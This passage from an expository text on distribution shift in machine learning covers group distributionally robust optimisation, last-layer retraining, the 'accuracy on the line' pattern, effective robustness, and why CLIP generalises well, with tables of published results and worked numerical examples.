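where E_g is the average over group g and ℓ is the loss on one example. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the data, so a group with 1% of the examples contributes only 1% of that average.

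An upper bound on the worst group's loss also bounds the loss on any mixture of the groups. If L_g is the loss on group g and q_g is that group's share of the deployment data, the overall loss is Σ q_g L_g. This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest L_g. For example, a model with an error rate of at most 20% on each group has an error rate of at most 20% on any mixture of them, provided that the joint distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays the same.

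The guarantee means giving up some accuracy in easier cases. The earlier classifier gets 98% of class A and 60% of class B right, while a second one gets 85% of A and 80% of B right.

| Class mix | Accuracy, 98%/60% classifier | Accuracy, 85%/80% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 94.2% | 84.5% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| 10% A, 90% B | 63.8% | 80.5% |

If q is the share of class B, the first classifier's accuracy is 98 − 38q and the second's is 85 − 5q. The two are equal when q is 13/33, so the second classifier is more accurate once B exceeds about 39% of cases. A developer who is confident that B will stay below that share should keep the first classifier. The second is 9.7 points less accurate at the original mix, but 20 points more accurate if every case is B.

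### Training without group labels

Developers often don't know who belongs to which group. A speech recogniser may do badly on a minority accent, for example, while its developers have no record of which users have that accent. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, including Liang, point out in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) that the poor performance can get worse over time. People who get poor results stop using the service, their group's share of the training data shrinks, and the next version of the model works even less well for them.

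The method of Hashimoto and colleagues needs only a lower limit α on the smallest group's share of the data. It considers every distribution Q within a certain distance of the training distribution P, where the distance is the average of (Q/P − 1)² over P. They prove that a radius of (1/α − 1)² is large enough to include the distribution of any group with a share of at least α. The worst loss within that radius is therefore an upper limit on the loss of every such group.

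In practice, the method picks a threshold η and minimises the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)², where ℓ is the loss on an example. It ignores examples with a loss below the threshold and squares the excess for the rest, so training concentrates on the examples that the model handles worst. With a threshold of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 contributes 0 to the average, a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.04, and a loss of 1.5 contributes 1.

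Hashimoto and colleagues first simulated two groups of users who left at a rate equal to the classifier's error rate on their group. The groups started out equal in size, and one rule could classify both well. With ordinary training, small random differences built up, and in most runs accuracy on one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

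They then tested an autocomplete system on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, varying the mix, and asked 1,000 workers to retype tweets with the system's help. They used the workers' answers to simulate how each group of users would change over time. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so the gain may depend partly on this task.

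Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on a group's loss can be far too high. If a classifier is 90% accurate and the smallest group could be 10% of the data, all the errors could fall in one such group, so the method cannot guarantee an error rate below 100% there. The method also cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from a neglected minority, because both have high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

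### Why large networks need strong regularisation

Knowing the groups avoids much of this pessimism. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a feature that usually predicts the label but sometimes misleads:

- **Waterbirds:** 4,795 training photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. They pasted 95% of each kind onto its usual background, which left only 56 waterbirds on land.
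- **CelebA:** 162,770 celebrity faces, which the model must classify as blond or dark-haired. Only 1,387 are blond men.
- **MultiNLI:** 206,175 pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and only 1,521 pairs combine such a word with an implication.

Their training algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses. It scales each update by the weight of the example's group, and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

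With standard settings, training for the worst group made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI. The networks were so large that they could fit almost every training example, including those in the smallest group. When the loss is close to zero in every group, the average and the maximum are too, so there is no loss left to rebalance. The network may have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land while still relying on the background for new photographs. Garg and colleagues are concerned about weighted training in large networks for the same reason.

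Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the networks could fit the data, a technique called regularisation. For the image networks, they increased the usual penalty on large parameters by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. For the text network, where a larger penalty didn't help, they stopped training after 3 passes through the data instead of 20. The table shows accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

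| Dataset | Standard settings, ordinary training | Standard settings, group DRO | Strong regularisation, ordinary training | Strong regularisation, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone made ordinary training worse on both image datasets. A regularised network can't fit every example, and under ordinary training its errors concentrate in the rare group, where they barely affect the average. On Waterbirds, the regularised network with ordinary training got only 35.7% of its worst group right even in the training data, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. Waterbirds with standard settings is an exception to the general finding, since group DRO gained 17 points there even though both networks fitted the training data perfectly.

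A small group also loses more accuracy between training and testing. In the regularised Waterbirds network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. The adjustment is about eight times as large for a group of 56 as for a group of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

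A simpler alternative is to give every group the same total weight, which amounts to training for an equal mix. After tuning all three methods, Sagawa and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Dataset | Average, ordinary | Average, equal weights | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, equal weights | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
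| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal weights achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but did slightly worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI. Some groups are harder to fit than others, so equal weights need not produce equal losses. There may also be no weights for which minimizing the weighted average loss selects the model with the best worst case. Suppose developers choose between three models whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third has the best worst case, but its weighted average is always 0.6, and for any weights one of the other two has an average of 0.5 or less. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample and prove that it cannot arise when the loss is convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression, but this guarantee does not extend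 to neural networks.

### When the groups are unknown or wrong

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the trained classifier doesn't need labels for new inputs. Sagawa and colleagues tested how precise the labels must be by replacing gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. Group DRO can therefore help when someone has only a rough guess about which feature is misleading, but it still requires that guess.

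More recent methods infer the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts large pretrained models for data in tables. Its method's worst-group accuracy averaged 72.6% over five benchmarks with estimated groups and 73.7% with the true groups, compared with 71.8% for group DRO with the true groups. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) needs group labels for only 3% to 15% of the validation data, depending on the dataset, and reports better results than five other methods that require few or no group labels in training.

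Even when training doesn't require group labels, developers often need them to choose between models. According to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even the methods in its comparison that were designed to work without group labels used them to select the final model. *ProME* (2026) infers groups for training but still relies on known groups in its validation data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues offer a partial solution in *Change is Hard* (2023). They trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well without group labels.

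Validation data can also contain too few examples of the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their Waterbirds validation set and warned that tuning would otherwise be harder and noisier. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the harder case, with little data and the same misleading pattern in the training and validation sets. They found that having too few minority examples made model selection unreliable. They also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, but this worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

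### Shifts outside the family

Even correct group labels don't protect against a shift that the groups don't describe. Suppose the second classifier's 80% accuracy on class B is the average of 90% on one subtype and 70% on another, equally common one. If the harder subtype grows to nine-tenths of class B, accuracy on B falls to 72%, below the supposed worst case. The bound also doesn't cover subtypes absent from training, such as those in BREEDS.

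*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this weakness by changing the images within the minority group. On CelebA, a rival method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method before the change, but dropped by about 34.7% after it. The paper's method held up much better because it also allows for changes within each group. The test suits that method because it involves exactly this kind of shift. In a wider comparison, Yang and colleagues separated misleading correlations, rare attributes, rare classes and attributes absent from training, and similarly found that existing algorithms helped with only some of these shifts.

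Developers could respond by protecting against a wider family of distributions, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that training may then focus on implausible ones and produce an overly pessimistic model. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from income prediction in which the training and test distributions differed. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 3% with standard DRO, which did not use the groups, and 56% with group DRO. A new method that also allows for uncertainty within each group reached 61%, but its advantage over group DRO is uncertain because the standard deviations were 4 and 6 points.

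Sagawa and colleagues reply that known groups can still describe many important shifts, including differences between laboratory batches, artefacts in medical images and changes in patient demographics. This is a good argument for group DRO when developers have seen a model fail in one of these ways before, but it gives them less reason to rely on the bound at a new hospital, where equipment, patients and record-keeping may all differ.

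### What the worst group costs the others

In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI, and raised worst-group accuracy by 28, 41 and 11 points respectively. They consider the drop in average accuracy small, but it is certain if the mix of groups stays the same, whereas overall accuracy improves only if the rare group becomes more common. Developers may also value the worst-group improvement for its own sake if each group consists of people who deserve a working product.

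Raising worst-group accuracy can make a classifier's predictions of the rarer class less reliable. At the 90/10 mix, the first classifier answers "B" for 7.8% of inputs, and 77% of those answers are correct. The second answers "B" for 21.5% of inputs, but only 37% of those answers are correct, because it mislabels 15% of the much larger class A. If B is a disease, the second classifier catches more cases but also raises 7.5 times as many false alarms. Yang and colleagues found the same conflict in their experiments and describe a fundamental trade-off between worst-group accuracy and measures such as worst-case precision, which is the share of correct predictions for the class whose predictions are least often correct.

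Minimising the maximum error rate can also be a poor goal if one group is inherently harder to classify. Suppose one model has error rates of 2% on clear photographs and 40% on blurred ones, while another has 10% and 39%. The minimax rule selects the second model, although it is only one point better on blurred photographs and is eight points worse on clear ones. Hashimoto and colleagues connect their approach to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of improving the position of the worst-off, and acknowledge that it is open to the same criticisms, including that it is extremely risk-averse.

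### Ordinary training, tuned fairly

Some of the apparent advantage of specialised methods comes from weak comparisons. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including group DRO, on seven image datasets. Each dataset contained several domains, such as photographs, paintings, sketches and cartoons. They trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. They gave every method the same search over 20 settings and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

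They also compared three ways of choosing the final settings. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains.

| Basis for choosing settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out each training domain in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

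No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, even when the researchers could tune on data from the test domain, which developers would not normally have. Ordinary training also beat earlier published results for specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was because they used a larger network, altered the training images in more varied ways and tuned carefully. They note that the specialised methods might gain from the same improvements. About three-quarters of group DRO's deficit in the first row comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ordinary training scored 41.2%.

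This does not contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who also tuned ordinary training and still found gaps of 11 to 41 points. Their rare groups were in the training data, but an unseen domain is not a mixture of the training domains, so the minimax bound does not apply to it. Group DRO seems useful when a model performs poorly on a group that its developers already have examples of. These experiments give little reason to expect it to help with a new kind of input.

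### Retraining only the last layer

A method that needs less computation achieves similar gains on rare groups. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one fitted on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from each group. The rest of the network stays the same.

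This works if the network has learned the right features but gives too much weight to the misleading ones. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that on Waterbirds. An ordinary network got 73.8% of its worst group right on the usual photographs and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. When they trained a network on photographs with no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds were overriding what they had learned.

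| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

The new last layer roughly matched group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it scored 3 points lower. It needs group labels only for the validation data, and developers can fit it in minutes on a single graphics processor. It trains on an equal mix of the groups, with no worst-case objective. Much of the improvement attributed to minimax training may therefore come from having balanced, labelled examples of the rare groups.

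Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues placed an easily recognised digit above a photograph of a car or truck, so that the digit predicted the class perfectly in training. A new last layer could not then reliably identify the vehicle. Santurkar and colleagues found a similar limit with the new subtypes in BREEDS.

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 have not produced a clear winner. Delzer and Bender found that methods based on explanations of a network's predictions generally beat both group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which alters images slightly so that the network's answer changes, then adds the altered copies to the training data. To make the comparison fair, they applied group DRO to an already biased network. Developers normally use it from the start of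 training, so the test may understate its performance. Other rankings mix results from different experiments. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for instance, takes all its group DRO figures from earlier papers.

Group DRO may also help much larger models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned language models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters. On that model, standard DRO lowered the loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a modified version with steadier, more selective weights lowered it by a further 34.4% on average across the groups. These are validation losses, so they don't measure how the model would perform on a group it had not seen.

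*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) focuses on the training data rather than the training objective, and studies how each subgroup's share of the data affects later performance. Developers who can still collect examples may be able to improve performance on a neglected group by adding more examples from it, instead of relying on the training algorithm to make up for the shortage.

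## Training on broader data

Adding examples from a neglected group helps only if developers know which group is neglected. Training on a wider range of data might also protect a model against shifts that nobody anticipated. Models that are more accurate on the original test set are usually more accurate on shifted data too, but a few do better on shifted data than this pattern predicts. The clearest examples were trained on much broader data.

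### A straight line through thousands of models

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, every model's accuracy fell but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested how far this pattern extends by running 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 with some technique meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. Some conditions were synthetic, such as blurred or noisy copies of the test images. Seven were natural shifts, which use unmodified images from a different source. One, ObjectNet, shows everyday objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

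In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues, including Liang, extended the test to satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. They plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on the original test set on one axis and accuracy on the shifted data on the other. For most shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. The table shows how closely a line fits, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

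| Original data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

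Longer training, a larger network or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Changing the amount of data had the same effect. CIFAR-10 models trained on as little as 1% of the training set lay on the same line as the rest.

If a shift behaves like this, developers can choose between models by their accuracy on the original test set. To predict how accurate the chosen model will be in a new setting, they also need labels from the shifted data to locate the line. In the cases that Miller and colleagues studied, the line ran below the diagonal of equal accuracy, so models were generally less accurate on the shifted data than on the original test set.

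### Why the axes are stretched

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in ordinary percentages would not fit over a wide range. Miller and colleagues therefore stretched both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3.

Suppose the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale. A model with 84.1% accuracy on the original data is at 1 on that scale, so the line puts it at 0.7 on the shifted data, which is 75.8%. A model with 97.7% accuracy goes from 2 to 1.4, which is 91.9%. The first model loses 8.3 percentage points and the second loses 5.8. Both follow the same line, so the better model's smaller drop is not evidence that it has learned anything special about the shift.

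Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines could arise. Two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, each form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, centred at yμ with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x, so its accuracy is

acc0 = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

The shift multiplies the spread σ by γ and replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction. Putting these into the same formula gives

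Φ⁻¹(acc\*) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc0) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but when the dimension d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so this term shrinks roughly as 1/√d.

The argument fails if θ and Δ are related. An attacker who knows θ can choose Δ to do the most damage, and models with equal original accuracy may then differ greatly in accuracy after the shift. Pretraining could have the opposite effect, because a model that has already learned from data containing information about Δ can lie above the line. Broader data might help in this way, although real photographs are far more complicated than two round clouds of points.

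### Measuring robustness against the line

Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line gives for its original score:

ρ(f) = acc\*(f) − L(acc0(f))

Suppose L, the line fitted to standard models, has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.25 on the probit scale. One hypothetical model scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one, and a second scores 90% and 76%. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to 0.84 on the probit scale, and 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.25 is 0.51, so L predicts that the first model will score about 69% on the shifted test. It scored 75%, so its effective robustness is about 6 points. L predicts 82% for the second model, so its effective robustness is about −6 points.

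A user choosing between the two models should still take the second, which is more accurate on both tests. Effective robustness is useful for comparing training methods because it distinguishes methods that help specifically with the shift from those that improve the model in general.

A model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses moves it above the line. If a model on the line in this example, with 80% accuracy in distribution and 69% under shift, guesses among a thousand classes on half its inputs, its accuracies fall to about 40% and 35%. A model on the line with 40% accuracy in distribution would score 32% under shift, so guessing has added about 3 points of effective robustness.

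Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes. They found a case in which this measure conflicts with effective robustness. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately perturbed images, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. But it lowered the shifted accuracy of ResNet-50, a common type of network, by an average of 8.5 points.

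Few techniques passed both tests in 2020. Robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness to natural shifts, at 0.24 on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Only training on more diverse data helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One model trained with 300 million extra images dropped 7.5 points on the rebuilt test instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. Taori and colleagues concluded that progress on real data would probably need new algorithmic ideas.

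### Shifts without a line

The linear trend between accuracy on familiar and new data breaks down in Camelyon17, a WILDS task that tests tumour detection at a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Altering the training images more aggressively reduced but did not eliminate it.

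Artificial noise can also weaken the linear trend. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, R² fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs. Their Gaussian model predicts this difference, because a linear trend should appear if the shift scales the existing variation equally in all directions.

Researchers disagree about whether higher accuracy on the original data can come with lower accuracy on shifted data. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found a linear relationship between the two only on some tasks. On others, models with the same original accuracy varied widely on shifted data, no models transferred, or the two accuracies showed no clear relationship. The paper found no falling trends and still recommended maximising original accuracy. Teney, Oh and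 colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found falling trends on Camelyon17 and on four of the five other datasets they examined. They used a more varied set of models, which may explain the difference. Where the trend falls, developers who select models by original accuracy will miss the ones that work best after the shift.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the usual positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A model can use the irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels, and a shift that changes those features then causes new errors.

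For a hospital, Camelyon17 is a more relevant example than the rebuilt ImageNet test. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* found that accuracy on one shifted dataset predicted accuracy on another better than any measure taken on the original data. It is therefore worth testing a model at a second hospital before selling it to a third, even if the two hospitals differ.

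### CLIP and the reason for its robustness

In 2021, OpenAI's image model CLIP scored much further above the line on the rebuilt ImageNet test than any model in Taori and colleagues' comparison. CLIP learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. Its contrastive training objective rewards the model for matching each image with its own text rather than with the text of other images. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short description of each class and CLIP picks the description that fits best. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the task.

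According to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, most ImageNet models lose 12 percentage points on the rebuilt test, while CLIP models lose 6. If an ImageNet model and a CLIP model both scored 75% on ImageNet, they would score 63% and 69% on the new images, so CLIP's effective robustness would be 6 points. CLIP's accuracy also fell less on many other shifts.

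CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that the cause of its robustness was unclear from this result. Fang and colleagues examined five candidates: the number of training images, the range of images, the use of text in training, the use of text descriptions at test time, and the contrastive objective. The size and design of the network were less likely causes, because CLIP's creators had varied both without affecting robustness.

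Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of training images alone as an explanation for effective robustness. Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size, which made the models less accurate but did not change their effective robustness. A random sample of ImageNet has the same range of images as the whole, so these experiments varied quantity while holding breadth constant.

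To isolate the effect of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images and this text, as CLIP does, and another, with the same image network, on the images and their usual class labels. The text-trained models stayed close to the line for ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from language did not make them more robust.

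They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping a broad set of images but removing the language model. They took 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr and first trained a network on the images alone. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and used the matches as labels, so a photograph was labeled "church" if its caption contained that word. This procedure was about as accurate as CLIP's method on the same photographs. In further tests, they found that the text descriptions and the contrastive objective contributed little or nothing.

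Fang and colleagues concluded that the diversity of training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because developers who train on them do not need to label hundreds of millions of varied images by hand.

The evidence on text comes from weak models, however. In Fang and colleagues' comparison of different captions, the best model scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, so applying the result to CLIP requires a large extrapolation. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. There is also no agreed way to measure "diversity". The model with an effective robustness of −0.2 points had trained on 300 million images, and its developers could not have known from the number of images that the data would bring no benefit.

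Some of the gain may also come from never having trained on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10 without further training. These models could not have learned the peculiarities of CIFAR-10, and they lay above the usual line, closer to the diagonal. Two CLIP models lay only slightly above the line, below the ImageNet models. On this shift, then, the advantage of not having trained on CIFAR-10 did not depend on web-scale data.

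### How fine-tuning can undo the gain

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model to improve it on their own task, continuing its training on labelled examples. This can reduce robustness. Fang and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images fell on the same line as models trained from scratch. They were more accurate on both the original and the shifted data, but their accuracy on the shifted data was no higher than the line would predict. On wildlife photographs, fine-tuned models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from more angles than the training cameras do, which would help with new cameras but not with satellite images taken from overhead.

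*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), which Liang co-wrote, explains how the loss can happen. Fine-tuning usually starts with good pretrained features and a new last layer that hasn't been trained on the task. The early errors come mostly from the last layer, but training adjusts the whole network to reduce them. The features change more for inputs like those in the fine-tuning data than for other inputs, so the same last layer no longer fits both.

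A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. A model computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight v. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂, so the pretrained values b₁ = b₂ = 1 give the right feature. The input x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example but not always in deployment. The new weight v starts at zero.

Each training step changes b₂ in proportion to x₂, which is 0 in the fine-tuning data, so b₂ stays fixed. v and b₁ change together until v·b₁ = 1, when the model fits the fine-tuning data perfectly. If the steps are very small, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1. Solving the two equations gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model outputs 0.79 instead of 1. The pretrained model had a feature that would have given the right answer, and smaller steps would not have prevented the error.

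The remedy is to train the last layer first while keeping the rest of the network fixed, then fine-tune everything. In the example, the first stage raises v from 0 to 1. The model then makes no errors on the fine-tuning data, so the second stage changes nothing, and the model's answer for the new input is 1.

Real features are never perfect, so the second stage can still improve them. Training only the last layer preserves the features but cannot adapt them to the task, which limits accuracy on data like the fine-tuning set. Full fine-tuning does well on such data but can do worse than last-layer training when the shift is large. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* reports that the two-stage method was more accurate than full fine-tuning on both kinds of data. The first stage resembles Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, but it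 needs no group labels because it is meant to protect the features rather than rebalance them.

### Whether the web already contains the test

A sketch of a dog is a shifted input for a model trained only on photographs, but it may be an ordinary one for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images from the web, many of them drawings. CLIP's success on sketches could then be due to familiar data, in which case its effective robustness would be weak evidence of how well it handles inputs that are rare on the web.

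*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested one version of this objection. The researchers removed training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own training images did, then trained new models on the rest. The new models lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet models with similar accuracy on the original test set. Close copies of the test images therefore cannot alone explain CLIP's results.

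That experiment does not answer a broader version of the objection. Removing the sketches most similar to the test sketches can leave many other sketches in the training data, and a model could learn from those how drawings represent objects. To test this, researchers would have to remove a whole style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) argues that web-scale data have made the old tests hard to interpret. Researchers designed those tests to contain styles absent from training, but a dataset that covers most of the web may include them all.

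Separating the styles is difficult. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, a large collection of web images, and 12,000 from the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets. They counted an image as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. Almost all the test sets that researchers had assumed to contain a single style also contained some images of another. A score on "sketches" may therefore include results on a few photographs, and vice versa.

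*LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data, and also reports tests on human volunteers. Such a benchmark can become outdated in the same way as the old ones, because once its images are public they can enter the next web-scale training set.

Whether the overlap matters depends on how the model is used. A company that sorts customers' photographs benefits from a model that has seen every common style, whether the model extrapolates or memorizes. The same test scores are less reassuring for a hospital with a new type of scanner, since few of that scanner's images will be on the web.

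### When misleading features still work in the test

Broad test sets can also fail to reveal whether models rely on misleading features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark on which the line appears is unsuitable for testing this. If a misleading feature predicts the label in both the original and the shifted data, a model that relies on it more heavily does better on both, and the points form a rising line. They derive the conditions under which a shift would expose this reliance, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. The line appeared in most of the leading datasets they examined.

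Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many patients in its data already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube could score well at any hospital whose X-rays also included treated patients, but it would miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

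Average accuracy can hide this problem even when the test data contain it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They searched for large subsets of these examples on which models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse.

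Models' accuracy on the original data had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system. On a subset of 55,000 of those X-rays (77%), the correlation was −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some affecting the lining of the lungs.

Such a reversal is possible because the average also depends on the size of the differences. Suppose the model with the higher original accuracy is 2 points worse on 77% of patients and 20 points better on the other 23%. It is then about 3 points better overall, and a hospital that compared only the averages would choose the model that is worse for most of its patients.

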